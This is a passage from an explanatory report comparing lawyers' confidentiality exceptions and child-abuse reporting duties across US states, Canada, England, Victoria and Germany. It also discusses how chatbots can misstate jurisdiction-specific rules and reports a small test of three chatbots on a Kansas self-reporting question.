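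California's version of Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to act only as far as the state's confidentiality law allows. The same change in the facts therefore creates a duty to disclose under the Model Rules but not in California.

The fraud case is similarly easy to get wrong, because permission to disclose can become a duty. Model Rule 4.1 requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact to a third person if silence would amount to assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. Rule 1.6 now permits disclosure of this fraud, so she can no longer rely on that exception. Usually she can avoid assisting the client by refusing further work and withdrawing. If she keeps working for the client, or if investors would still be relying on her documents after she withdraws, she may have to tell them.

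The ABA added the present fraud exceptions only in 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed. UMKC's *Model Rule 1.6*, teaching material from a law school in Kansas City, describes a 1991 proposal to let lawyers reveal information to repair the results of a client's fraud, which the ABA's House of Delegates rejected after sharp debate. At the time, some authority supported a "noisy withdrawal", in which the lawyer resigns in a way that signals a problem without revealing the secret. A chatbot that learned from older commentary could therefore tell a lawyer that the Model Rules forbid her to reveal the fraud. It would be wrong about the current Model Rules, but its conclusion that she may not reveal the fraud would still fit California.

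### New Jersey requires disclosure, even to prevent financial loss

New Jersey's Rule 1.6(b) uses "shall" where the Model Rule uses "may". The rule, as set out in New Jersey Courts' *Report of the Supreme Court Working Group on the Duty of Confidentiality* (2020), requires a lawyer to reveal information to the proper authorities to prevent a "criminal, illegal or fraudulent act" that she reasonably believes is likely to cause death, substantial bodily harm, or substantial injury to someone's finances or property. She must do the same to prevent an act likely to perpetrate a fraud on a court.

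New Jersey's rule differs from the Model Rule in scope as well as in its verb. The harm need only be likely, and the duty covers acts by anyone, not just the client, even if nobody used the lawyer's services. In the variation where another firm drafted the share documents, the Model Rules forbid the lawyer to reveal the fraud, but New Jersey still requires her to reveal it.

New Jersey's exception is narrower in one respect. It requires a criminal, illegal or fraudulent act, so a danger that involves no wrongdoing doesn't trigger it.

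New Jersey also has its own definition of reasonable belief. The lawyer's information must have some foundation in fact and amount to prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would prove the point if nobody contradicted it. She does not have to investigate. In the fraud case, the client's admission would meet this standard.

The rule requires a lawyer to tell the authorities, so phoning only the witness or the investors does not satisfy it. Once she has reported to the authorities, another paragraph lets her tell the people at risk too. A lawyer who asks a chatbot "can I warn them?" needs to hear about both the duty to report and the permission to warn.

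The duty to disclose covers only acts that the lawyer can still prevent, so a different exception applies to the investors who have already paid. Justia's *Attorney-Client Confidentiality*, a New Jersey ethics opinion, quotes that exception, under which a lawyer "may" reveal information to repair the consequences of a client's fraud if the client used the lawyer's services for it. A New Jersey lawyer must therefore disclose information to stop Friday's payments, but she can choose whether to do so to recover last month's.

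New Jersey does not always favour disclosure. When the working group reported in 2020, a New Jersey lawyer whose client confessed to a crime for which someone else was in prison had to keep the confession secret, because the crime had already happened and disclosure could not prevent it. Massachusetts and Alaska allowed disclosure in that situation. A chatbot could not get these answers right by ranking states from most to least secretive.

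### California allows disclosure only to save life or limb

Section 6068(e)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". The California Legislature's *CA AB1987*, a bill that reproduces the section, also includes the exception in 6068(e)(2), under which a lawyer "may, but is not required to" reveal information to prevent a criminal act that she reasonably believes is likely to result in someone's death or substantial bodily harm. Daily Journal's *When confidentiality meets crime* calls this the only stated exception to the confidentiality rule.

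The gold mine shares put nobody in physical danger, so the exception doesn't cover them, even though the client used the lawyer's documents. She must not help him any further. She can urge him to stop, ask him to consent to disclosure, and withdraw from the work, but she cannot warn Friday's investors herself. A court might later order her to testify, because California's privilege does not protect a client who sought legal services to commit a fraud. That exception applies only to privilege, so it does not let her volunteer the information now.

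Even in the witness case, California attaches conditions that the Model Rule leaves out. State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018) lists them under the state's Rule 1.6. Before disclosing, the lawyer must, if it is reasonable in the circumstances, try in good faith to persuade the client not to act and tell him that she can or will disclose. She may reveal only what is necessary, and only to people who can prevent the harm. An anonymous tip to the witness or the police may be the best course. If the client gives up the plan, she loses the right to disclose. If she does disclose, she normally has to tell him and withdraw from the case.

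The harm does not have to be imminent, so a Californian lawyer need not wait until Tuesday morning to disclose the plan. She can also stay silent, because neither the statute nor the rule requires disclosure. *Proposed Amended Rules AI clean redline* (2026), a draft of AI-related amendments to California's rules, keeps the paragraph under which a lawyer who stays silent does not violate the rule.

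California's exception also requires a criminal act, which can matter as much as the difference between "may" and "must". McGuireWoods' *Confidentiality* describes a 1962 Minnesota case in which defence lawyers learned from a doctor that the plaintiff had an aortic aneurysm that could have killed him. They didn't tell him, and the court held that they had no duty to while the two sides were opponents. Under the current Model Rule, a lawyer could reveal the aneurysm if death was reasonably certain. California's exception would not cover it, because an undiagnosed illness is not a crime.

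### Other states combine these choices differently

According to Flatt, every state has some version of the exception for death and serious injury, and each version either permits or requires disclosure. States differ more on financial harm. Garon (2024) notes in *Ethics 3.0* that many jurisdictions adopted the Model Rules whole while others adopted them rule by rule, and he cites ABA charts that compare the resulting versions. The charts help readers find the differences, but a lawyer still has to read her own state's current text.

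Illinois makes disclosure mandatory only for physical harm. Its Rule 1.6(c), quoted in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, requires a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Other paragraphs only permit disclosure to stop a client's crime or a fraud that uses the lawyer's services. Because the mandatory paragraph does not mention crime, it can apply to dangers that nobody intends. One lawyer asked the association whether he had to tell a court about a client who could not stop using heroin and whose own life was at risk. The question would be easier under California's rule because its exception covers only criminal acts.

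North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) also requires disclosure of reasonably certain death or serious injury. In Texas, a lawyer must disclose if she has information "clearly establishing" that a client is likely to commit a criminal or fraudulent act that will probably kill or seriously injure someone. She may also disclose to prevent the client's other crimes and frauds. Florida requires disclosure to prevent a client from committing any crime, so a lawyer there would have to reveal the gold mine scheme if it was criminal. Selling shares in a fictitious mine would almost certainly be a crime.

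Kansas and Missouri, which share a border, differ mainly on whether a lawyer may reveal a client's planned financial fraud. Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* allows a lawyer to reveal information to prevent the client from committing any crime. Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), as amended in 2017, permits disclosure to prevent death or substantial bodily harm but has no exception for financial fraud. A lawyer in Kansas City, Kansas, may therefore warn investors whom a client plans to defraud, while a lawyer in Kansas City, Missouri, must stay silent unless other law or a court order requires disclosure.

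The D.C. Bar's rule lets a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent serious physical harm, and also to prevent the bribery or intimidation of witnesses, jurors or court officials. Under that rule, the lawyer could reveal the client's plan even if he intends only to follow the witness home and frighten her. California's exception would not apply, because he does not threaten her with death or substantial bodily harm.

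In the fraud case, a federal rule could also permit disclosure if the mine company were an issuer of securities and the lawyer represented it before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA), the SEC's rule for lawyers allows disclosure to prevent a material violation of securities law that is likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. The SEC's rules also protect lawyers who comply in good faith from inconsistent state discipline, but some state bar officials have questioned whether the SEC can override state confidentiality law. Federal rules therefore permit a Californian securities lawyer to make a disclosure that state law prohibits.

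### Canada asks whether the danger is imminent

The leading Canadian case is Smith v. Jones, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1999. A man charged with a violent sexual assault on a prostitute told a psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill others. His lawyer had sent him for the assessment, so solicitor-client privilege covered the interview. The psychiatrist concluded that the man was dangerous, learned that the sentencing judge might never hear this, and asked the courts for permission to disclose it.

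The majority allowed disclosure, holding that public safety can override privilege. It named three factors: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a risk of serious bodily harm or death, and imminence. The group could be fairly large, like the prostitutes in one area of Vancouver in this case. Imminence meant a sense of urgency rather than a short interval, so a clear threat to kill someone on release from prison three years later could qualify. A remark made in a passing fit of anger usually would not. The dissenting judges wanted to protect more of what the man had told the psychiatrist.

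The court in Smith v. Jones decided when privilege can be set aside, but did not create a general duty to warn. Under the model code of the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, a lawyer likewise "may" disclose, but does not have to, when she reasonably believes there is an imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm and that disclosure is necessary to prevent it. Like the ABA's template, the code takes effect only when a regulator adopts a version of it. In Canada, that regulator is the law society of each province or territory.

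This exception covers the witness case, since the attack is days away, but not the fraud case. A Canadian lawyer must refuse to assist the fraud and may have to withdraw. Banks and many other businesses in Canada must report suspicious transactions, but lawyers are exempt.

### England can require a report about money but not about violence

A solicitor in England and Wales must keep clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) recognises in its guidance that a solicitor may feel compelled to break confidence to prevent a crime likely to cause serious bodily harm, and it can take this into account when deciding whether to act against her. In the witness case, then, she may be justified in speaking but has no professional duty to do so.

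In the fraud case, a solicitor may have a duty to report under a criminal statute rather than the SRA's code. Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires people who do certain kinds of regulated work to report knowledge or suspicion of money laundering. This work includes many financial and property transactions but not ordinary litigation. A solicitor in a firm normally reports to its nominated officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. Failing to report is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, and telling the client about a report can also be an offence.

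The duty concerns the proceeds of crime, so a planned fraud alone doesn't trigger it. If no investor had paid yet, there would be nothing to launder. In the fraud case, some investors have paid, and a client who holds or moves that money is probably laundering it.

A legal adviser does not have to report information she receives in privileged circumstances, for example when a client asks for advice about his legal position. This exception does not apply if the client gave her the information to further a crime. So if the promoter came to the solicitor for advice after his arrest, she would not have to report what he told her. If he is still giving her information so that she will prepare documents for the next sale, she probably does have to report it. A chatbot that answers "solicitors must report fraud" or "privilege prevents it" has not considered why the promoter gave her the information.

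### Both cases in each place

This table gives the answers for the original facts and leaves out the SEC's rule. The lawyer does not represent anyone in the brother's trial, and in the fraud case she stops work as soon as she learns the truth.

| Place | Client will break a witness's legs | Client will defraud more investors, using the lawyer's documents |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Model Rules | May | May |
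| New Jersey | Must tell the authorities | Must tell the authorities |
| Florida | Must | Must, if the fraud is a crime |
| Illinois | Must | May |
| Texas | Must | May |
| Kansas | May | May, if the fraud is a crime |
| District of Columbia | May | May |
| California | May, usually after trying to dissuade him | Must not |
| Missouri | May | Must not, unless other law or a court order requires it |
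| Canada (model code) | May, if the risk is imminent | Must not, unless other law requires it |
| England and Wales | No duty; the SRA may accept the reason for a breach | Must report suspected money laundering in regulated work, unless the information is privileged |

The duty to report depends on the profession as well as the place. In California, a therapist who heard the threat in the witness case would have to report it to the police, while a lawyer may keep it secret. In Texas, the lawyer must disclose it and the therapist does not have to. If a user gives her state as Texas but doesn't mention her profession, a chatbot cannot tell her whether she must disclose the threat.

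### An accurate quotation can be the wrong answer

Suppose the lawyer in the fraud case asks a chatbot whether she can warn the investors. The chatbot quotes Model Rule 1.6(b)(2), correctly notes that the client is using her services in the fraud, and concludes that she may warn them but does not have to.

She breaks a mandatory rule if she practises in New Jersey and stays silent, or a statute if she practises in California and warns them. The chatbot quotes the ABA's text accurately but wrongly treats a template as the law of the place where she works. If it added that "state rules may vary", that would be true, but she still wouldn't know that her own state doesn't leave this choice to her.

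In the fraud case, neither silence nor disclosure is safe in every state, so a chatbot has to ask where the lawyer practises before it can give any useful advice. In the witness case, every state in the table at least permits her to reveal a planned crime that will cause serious bodily harm. A chatbot that does not yet know her state could therefore tell her that a limited disclosure to the police is probably lawful, that some states require it, and that California expects her to try to dissuade the client first if that is reasonable.

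If the lawyer is licensed in California and her client is in New Jersey, she also has to work out which state's conduct rules apply to her.

### Should lawyers keep more secrets or fewer?

The main argument for strict confidentiality is that it prevents more harm than it conceals. McGuireWoods quotes the ABA's comment that lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given, and the law is upheld". A client who trusts his lawyer tells her about a harmful plan, and she can talk him out of it. If he expected her to report him, he would say nothing, and she couldn't dissuade him.

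This is plausible, but the comment relies on lawyers' experience rather than measurement. Its argument is also weak in the witness case once the client has heard and rejected the lawyer's advice. The New Jersey committee that recommended the state's exceptions in 1983 accepted that clients might become less candid, but concluded that lawyers still could not be instruments of their clients' crimes and frauds.

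Defenders of secrecy can answer that exceptions to confidentiality make clients less open even when nobody has made a threat, because a lawyer has to explain those exceptions at the outset. New Jersey's 2020 working group disagreed over how much this matters. Its majority wanted lawyers to reveal evidence that an innocent person was in prison, and thought that adding one more warning to the several lawyers already give would barely affect their conversations with clients. The minority feared that clients would hold back, especially from public defenders, whom they do not choose and may already distrust.

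That dispute concerned past crimes, and the minority saw future harm differently. A lawyer who learns of a planned crime can tell the client that she will have to report it unless he stops. A mandatory reporting rule might therefore strengthen her advice in the witness case. But the client must first tell her about the plan, and fear of a report could keep him from doing so.

Mandatory disclosure is also defended as more consistent, since under a permissive rule, whether the witness gets a warning depends on which lawyer her attacker hired. Some members of the New Jersey majority argued that a duty makes outcomes more uniform and spares the lawyer a painful choice between her client and a stranger. Others in the majority preferred discretion, which lets a lawyer weigh the whole situation. California's comments list factors the lawyer might consider, including how much time she has, whether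 the client has made and acted on similar threats before, and how badly disclosure would damage the client's rights.

The working group cited some evidence against the claim of uniformity, a 1994 survey of New Jersey lawyers by Lesley Levin. It found that lawyers often did not disclose clients' planned wrongdoing even when the rule required it and others faced substantial harm. This weakens the argument that "shall" guarantees protection, but it does not show that "may" would work better, because a survey in one state with a mandatory rule cannot measure how many of the same lawyers would have disclosed under a permissive one.

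Financial harm is the harder case. California's comments justify the state's single exception by "the overriding value of life". Money, unlike a life, can sometimes be recovered, but investors may never get their savings back once the promoter has spent them. The ABA compromises by allowing disclosure when the client has used the lawyer's own work to cause the loss. That gives the lawyer a way to undo harm she helped cause, but the investors' protection then depends on which lawyer drafted the documents. New Jersey avoids that result, but it requires lawyers to report some clients whose frauds they had no part in.

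### What a test with the state varied would show

A test could ask a chatbot about both cases in each of the eight US jurisdictions in the table, for a total of 16 questions. A chatbot that followed the Model Rules and always answered "may" would get eight right, but it would get a perfect score on a benchmark based only on the Model Rules.

Six of its eight errors would lead the lawyer to believe she could stay silent when she had to speak. The other two, the fraud cases in California and Missouri, would lead her to believe she could speak when she had to stay silent. The eight places were chosen for their differences, so the score of 50 percent is not an estimate for the country.

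Changing one fact in the fraud case would help show whether a chatbot was applying the named state's rule. Suppose another firm drafted the documents, and the lawyer only heard about the scheme from her client. Under the Model Rules and in the District of Columbia, the answer changes from "may" to "must not". It stays "must" in New Jersey and Florida, "may" in Illinois, Texas and Kansas, and "must not" in California and Missouri. A chatbot that changed its answer for every state would be following the ABA's Model Rules, regardless of which state it named.

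## Who must report suspected child abuse

A therapist's duty to protect and a lawyer's exceptions to confidentiality mostly concern future harm. Child abuse reporting laws also cover harm already done, and in some places they apply to people who aren't professionals.

A man of 40 tells his counsellor that an uncle sexually abused him when he was nine. The uncle now lives with a daughter and her two small children. The client doesn't know whether the uncle has harmed them, and he asks the counsellor to keep the abuse secret. In Washington State, the counsellor probably has to report it. In England she doesn't have to, and a new reporting law will not change that when it takes effect. In Germany she may tell the authorities, but she normally has to try other steps first. In the Australian state of Victoria, whether she must report it depends on what kind of counsellor she is.

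### What a reporting law has to settle

A mandated reporter is someone the law requires to report suspected abuse to an authority. In the US, the federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act requires every state to have mandated reporters but leaves most of the details to the states. The details below come from the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a survey of state law as of May 2023 by the federal Child Welfare Information Gateway.

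By the survey's count, 46 states name health workers among those who must report suspected child abuse, 44 name school staff, and 38 name counsellors, therapists and other mental health professionals. Twelve states name people who process film or photographs, and six name computer technicians.

In most states, a mandated reporter must make a report once she suspects abuse or has reason to believe it has happened. She does not need proof. This standard is lower than the one New Jersey sets for lawyers who learn of a planned crime.

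States also differ in what must be reported. Their laws cover neglect as well as abuse, and a few also cover other specific situations. In Maine, mandated reporters must report if they have reasonable cause to suspect that a child is not living with the child's own family, for example because someone has placed the child elsewhere without court authorisation.

Whether a school counsellor can meet the duty by telling the principal depends on the state. In nine states, an employee in an institution tells its head, who must then make the report. In ten, the employee reports to the child protection authority first and informs the institution afterwards. Indiana is in both groups because its hospital staff follow the first procedure and its school staff the second. Deadlines vary too. California requires an immediate phone call and a written report within 36 hours, while Washington allows up to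 48 hours for the report.

The law must also specify which confidentiality privileges still apply and what happens to someone who doesn't report. In most US states, failing to report suspected abuse is a crime, usually a minor one. Other countries have very different penalties.

### Everyone, or a list of professions

In Texas, a man who hears his neighbour hitting a child every night must report it. In California, he may report it but doesn't have to unless his job makes him a mandated reporter.

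Texas is one of 17 states that require everyone to report suspected child abuse, according to the Children's Bureau. An older edition of the survey, Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect*, counted 18, so both numbers are in use. The bureau calls its figures approximate. Its list of 17 omits Florida, which is questionable because Florida's statute also requires anyone who suspects abuse by a caregiver to report it.

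Four of the 17 states (Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming) name no professions. The other 13 name some professions but also require everyone else to report, which makes their statutes easy to misread. Someone who finds the Texas provision on "professionals" could conclude that the neighbour has no duty to report, when another part of the same section requires him to.

The opposite mistake is to assume that people whose profession is not on a state's list have no duty to report. Only 38 states list counsellors or therapists, but the other 12 are all among the 17 that require everyone to report, so counsellors are mandated reporters in all 50 states. The survey found clergy on the lists of 29 states, and another 14 covered them by requiring everyone to report, which makes 43 before any exceptions for confession.

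A chatbot that doesn't know the neighbour's state can still usefully tell him that he may report suspected abuse, because every state allows anyone to do so. In the 17 states where he must report it, that advice is incomplete. The same advice would be less safe for a lawyer or a priest, whose other duties may forbid a report.

### Lawyers and clergy

Most states' reporting laws limit the privileges that would otherwise let someone stay silent. They most often deny doctor-patient and spousal privilege, and most often preserve attorney-client privilege. Many also preserve clergy-penitent privilege, but usually only for confession or something close to it.

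Texas's reporting statute applies to lawyers, clergy, doctors and mental health professionals even when the information would otherwise be privileged. A Texas lawyer who suspects that her client is abusing a child therefore cannot rely on the state's conduct rules alone, because the statute can require disclosure when those rules do not.

In Connecticut, Mississippi and New Jersey, the reporting laws do not address privilege, so whether privileged communications are exempt may depend on the rules of evidence. A chatbot that read the whole New Jersey reporting statute could still wrongly conclude that there is no exception.

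Louisiana has a more specific exception for mental health and social services practitioners, who do not have to report when a lawyer engages them to help provide legal services to a child. So the same social worker could be a mandated reporter in one job and not in another.

### Washington's law on confession

In May 2025, Washington State passed Senate Bill 5375, which made clergy mandated reporters and required them to report even abuse they learned about in confession. Courthouse News reported that they still could not be forced to testify about those conversations in court. Under the original law, a priest who kept such a secret faced up to 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine, according to The Roys Report's *Washington State Keeps Clergy Mandated Reporters But Shields Confessional*.

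Catholic bishops sued on 29 May, before the law took effect, arguing that it violated their freedom of religion. The US government joined the case on their side. On 18 July Judge David Estudillo held that the bishops would probably win on that claim and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks enforcement while a case continues. The order covered confession to Catholic priests in the state's three dioceses, and the state promised not to enforce the rule against other clergy in the meantime.

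The state then settled. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Motion to Enter Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment and Order* (2025), dated 14 October, permanently bars the state and its county prosecutors from enforcing the law against clergy for what they learn solely in confession or in other communications that the clergy privilege protects. The state agreed not to appeal. A parallel settlement ended a second lawsuit by other religious organisations.

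Clergy in Washington remain mandated reporters for anything they learn outside confession, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General stressed when it announced the settlement. A priest who hears about abuse only in confession does not have to report it. He must report it if he sees bruises on the child at a church picnic, or if the child's aunt tells him about the abuse in an ordinary conversation.

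Because of this history, a chatbot could give the priest three wrong answers. If it relied on law from before 2025, it would tell him that he is not a mandated reporter. If it relied on the 2025 statute, it would tell him to reveal confessions, because an injunction stops enforcement without changing the statute's text. If it had learned only from headlines about the bishops' victory, it might tell him that the whole law no longer applies.

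The Washington order does not bind other states, and six of them do not accept the clergy privilege as a reason for not reporting: New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Texas and West Virginia. A challenge to those laws might fail. Part of the order forbids Washington to deny clergy an exception that it allows other reporters, so unequal treatment was one of the law's weaknesses. Clergy would find it harder to make that objection in Texas, where lawyers and doctors also lose their privileges.

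### Adults who describe their own childhood

The client in the uncle case is no longer a child, and states disagree about whether this ends the duty to report.

Washington's reporting duty does not cover childhood abuse discovered after the victim has become an adult, unless there is reasonable cause to believe that other children are or may be at risk from the same person. With two children in the uncle's home, that exception probably applies, and the client's request for secrecy does not remove the duty.

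In Texas, a person who has reasonable cause to believe that an adult was abused as a child must report it if they decide in good faith that disclosure is necessary to protect another child, or an elderly or disabled person. Because the duty depends on this judgment, two careful counsellors could disagree about whether disclosure is necessary and both comply with the law.

Maryland's attorney general advised in 1993 that the state's reporting duty covers past abuse even when the victim is now an adult. If the uncle lived alone and never saw children, a counsellor in Maryland would still have to report the abuse, while one in Washington probably would not.

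### England has passed a duty that has not begun

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law by Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. It creates a duty to report child sexual abuse in England, but that duty is not yet in force. In June, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that she expected it to start no earlier than 12 months after Royal Assent, which would be 29 April 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Offences against Children*, 2026).

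Until then, the older framework still applies. Enable Law's *Introduction of mandatory reporting duties* describes it as strongly encouraging reporting but not consistently requiring it. Under official guidance and professional standards, people who work with children should refer their concerns. Since 2015, teachers and regulated health and social care professionals in England and Wales have also had a narrow statutory duty to tell the police when they find that a girl under 18 has undergone female genital mutilation.

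The new duty will apply to adults who carry out a "relevant activity" in England, which includes teaching children, treating them or coaching them in sport, whether paid or as a volunteer. Under section 85 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who has reason to suspect a child sex offence during that activity must tell the police or the local authority as soon as practicable. They may wait up to seven days if they reasonably believe that reporting would endanger a child or that someone else will report it within that time. The duty covers only sexual offences, so it will not require a teacher to report beatings or neglect.

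Section 87 then limits what counts as a reason to suspect. It contains five cases and excludes all others:

- The person witnesses the offence.
- A child tells her something that would make a reasonable person in her role suspect one.
- Someone tells her something that suggests he has committed one himself.
- She sees an image, or hears a recording, that appears to capture one.
- She sees an image that may be illegal to possess.

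The list does not include an adult's account of abuse by someone else, so the counsellor in the uncle case will have no duty under the Act even after it comes into force. If she treats only adults, her work will usually fall outside "relevant activity" as well. A school counsellor would have a duty if one of the children in the house told her what the uncle was doing, because that is the second case on the list.

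Penalties also differ from the American pattern. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, failing to report will not be a crime, but it can lead to a ban from working with children and to action by a professional regulator. Stopping someone else from reporting, for example when a head teacher pressures a colleague into silence, will be a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

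The government defends this by arguing that criminal penalties would discourage people from volunteering or entering the professions. The case for having a duty comes from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which reported in 2022. It heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult and seen nothing happen, often because the adult put an institution's reputation first.

Whether England's reporting duty covers confession is disputed. Premier Christian News' *New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse* reported in August 2026 that hearing confession is not a regulated activity and so falls outside the duty. A Home Office spokesman replied that there are no religious exemptions for people who work or volunteer with children. These statements can both be true, since an activity can fall outside the duty without a specific exemption. England might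 then reach much the same result as Washington without a court case or a clause about religion.

A separate English duty, already in force since 30 September 2026, applies to organisations instead of individuals. Bodies such as schools, local authorities and NHS trusts must share information relevant to a child's welfare with one another, unless sharing it would harm the child more than withholding it. Mondaq's *What Education Providers Need To Know About The New Safeguarding Information Sharing* explains that the duty covers information about other people connected to the child and does not depend on parental consent. If the counsellor works for an NHS trust, the trust may have to pass on what her client told her about the uncle, but the duty does not apply to her if she practises alone.

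### Victoria and Germany

Victoria has two overlapping reporting duties. Under its child protection law, members of listed professions must report when they believe on reasonable grounds that a child needs protection from physical injury or sexual abuse. The list includes doctors, nurses, teachers, school counsellors, registered psychologists and, since 2020, clergy, who must report even what they hear in confession. A counsellor outside these professions has no duty under that law but may still report.

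The second duty comes from Victoria's criminal law. Any adult who reasonably believes that another adult has committed a sexual offence in the state against a child under 16 must tell the police, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence for failing to do so is three years in prison. Two of the exceptions fit the uncle case. One applies if the victim is at least 16 when he discloses the abuse and asks for it to be kept secret. The other covers what the victim of a sexual offence tells a counsellor in confidence.

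The client's wish can therefore free a Victorian counsellor from the criminal duty, but not from the child protection duty. A counsellor who is a registered psychologist must report if she believes that the two children need protection from the uncle. An unregistered counsellor with the same belief would not have to.

In Germany, confidentiality is the default. Under the criminal code, doctors, psychologists, lawyers and some kinds of counsellor who reveal clients' secrets without authority face up to a year in prison or a fine. However, a federal child protection law lets many of these professionals disclose concerns about a child under certain conditions. When they find serious signs that a child is in danger, they should discuss the situation with the child and the parents and encourage them to accept help, as long as this does not put the child at greater risk. They can also consult a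 child protection specialist without naming the family. If these steps fail or have no prospect of success, they may inform the youth welfare office.

For most professions on the German list, the last step, informing the office, is optional. Since 2021, however, doctors and other health professionals "should" inform the office without delay if they judge that an urgent danger requires the office to act. This is stronger than a permission, but it is not an American-style reporting duty, which carries a penalty for failing to report. A chatbot would overstate the rule for doctors if it translated it as "must report" and understate it if it described all of German law as "may report".

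### The uncle case in four places

| Place | Does the counsellor have to report? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Probably yes, within 48 hours | Whether other children may be at risk from the uncle |
| England | No, now or under the new Act; her employer may have to share the information | Who told her about the abuse, and where she works |
| Victoria | Yes if she belongs to a listed profession and believes the children need protection; otherwise no | Her profession |
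| Germany | No; she may inform the youth welfare office | Whether other help can avert the danger |

In three of the four places, the counsellor could also disclose without a duty to. An English counsellor can rely on the public interest, as Dr Egdell did, if the danger to the children outweighs her client's interest in secrecy. She should still talk to him first. He may agree to a report once he understands that it is about the children's safety now and not only his own past.

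A chatbot would mislead a counsellor most if it applied one country's approach in another. An American answer, "you are a mandated reporter", could lead a German counsellor to call the authorities at once and break the law on secrecy. A German answer could lead a counsellor in Washington to spend weeks encouraging the family to accept help and miss the 48-hour deadline for reporting.

### Crisis counsellors who do not know where a child lives

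Crisis line workers have faced the problem of missing locations for years. *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* (Schwab-Reese, Kanuri and Cash, 2019) is a study of a US service whose counsellors had to report child abuse. The system anonymised texters' details, so counsellors learned a name or address only if the texter chose to give it.

The researchers read all 244 conversations, comprising 24,730 messages, that led the service to make a mandated report between October 2015 and July 2017. The texters were between 7 and 17 years old, and 14 on average. Forty-four percent of the conversations began with a disclosure of abuse. The service trained its counsellors to explain that they were mandated reporters and would have to report the abuse of a minor if they had enough identifying information. A child who read this knew that giving an address could lead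 to a report.

Some children evidently did not want a report. The researchers also drew a random sample of 50 conversations that contained words such as "abuse" or "molested". Some of these described child maltreatment but had not led to a report, for two main reasons. More than half of these texters were describing past events, and others had withheld a name, a location or another detail that a report needed. Some feared that their parents would find out, and some did not want to deal with child protection services again.

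This is modest evidence that a reporting duty can make children less willing to say who they are. It cannot show how often that happens, because the main sample contains only conversations that ended in a report and the comparison sample is small. The study also has no comparison with a service that promised secrecy, so it cannot show whether more children would have accepted help from one. Under England's Act, ministers may exempt services from the duty if they benefit children by working confidentially.

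Only 51 of the study's 244 conversations mentioned sexual abuse. The other 193 concerned physical or psychological abuse or neglect, which England's new reporting duty covers only if a sexual offence is also involved.

The paper notes that reporting rules vary by state, but then states for the whole United States that mandated reporters do not have to report when adults describe abuse in their own childhood. In Washington and Texas, however, a danger to other children can make a report mandatory, and the Maryland attorney general's advice conflicts with the paper's rule. The paper treats past abuse of a child who is now safe in the same way. One of its examples of a past event is a message from a child whose parent had sexually abused them until two years earlier. Washington's duty covers a child who "has suffered" abuse, so the two-year gap would not by itself end the duty.

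A crisis counsellor needs a location to know which authority can reach the child and which state's law she has to follow. The study documents only the first use, since it does not record whether counsellors asked for a state in order to check its rules. Someone who asks a chatbot about a reporting duty also leaves out their location, but usually for a different reason. A frightened child may hide an address on purpose, while a teacher asking about her duty probably just didn't think to mention her state and would normally give it if the chatbot asked.

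### What a chatbot would have to ask

Results from general legal tests such as *CrossLex* are only indirect evidence of how well chatbots handle these duties. A model could do well on such a test and still omit that England's duty has not started or that a court has blocked part of Washington's law.

A direct test could present the uncle case with some facts left out and record which ones a chatbot asks for. If the counsellor is in Washington, the chatbot needs to find out whether the uncle has contact with children. In Victoria, it has to ask for her exact profession. In England, it should ask who told her about the abuse and whether she works for an organisation that has to share information. In Germany, it should ask whether anyone has tried to help the family yet. A chatbot that asks for these details before it asks where the counsellor is cannot know which of them matter.

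## Chatbots asked about the rules of a named place

If a user names the place in her question, a chatbot doesn't need to ask where she is. *Does Generative AI Know Legal Ethics?* (Hoeflich, 2025), published on 31 October, reports a small test using such a question. Michael Hoeflich, a law professor, devised the test with Russ Fischer, the technology chief of a Kansas AI consultancy. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity whether a lawyer licensed and practising in Kansas who believes he has broken the state's conduct rules must report himself. The question named Kansas three times.

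The best-supported answer is yes. ChatGPT pointed that way, while Claude and Perplexity said no.

### Kansas dropped the word "another"

As with client confidences, the ABA has a model rule on reporting lawyers' misconduct, and some states have rewritten it. Model Rule 8.3(a), as quoted in ABA Journal, requires a lawyer to report if she "knows that another lawyer has committed a violation" that raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness. This wording does not cover a lawyer's own violations.

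The official text of Kansas Courts' *Rule 8.3 Reporting Professional Misconduct* is broader and requires a Kansas lawyer to report "any action, inaction, or conduct which in his or her opinion constitutes misconduct" by an attorney. She is an attorney, so on its face the duty covers what she has done.

Kansas once used the template's phrases, including "another lawyer", but amended the paragraph in March 1999. Badgerow (2013), in *The Beam and the Mote*, compared the old and new versions and concluded that Kansas lawyers must now report themselves. According to Hoeflich, Badgerow cited three 2009 cases that found that failure to self-report violated the rule. Badgerow's overview is headed "No Definitive Guidance", so the point may be open to dispute, but a Kansas lawyer who relied on a "no" would be taking a serious risk.

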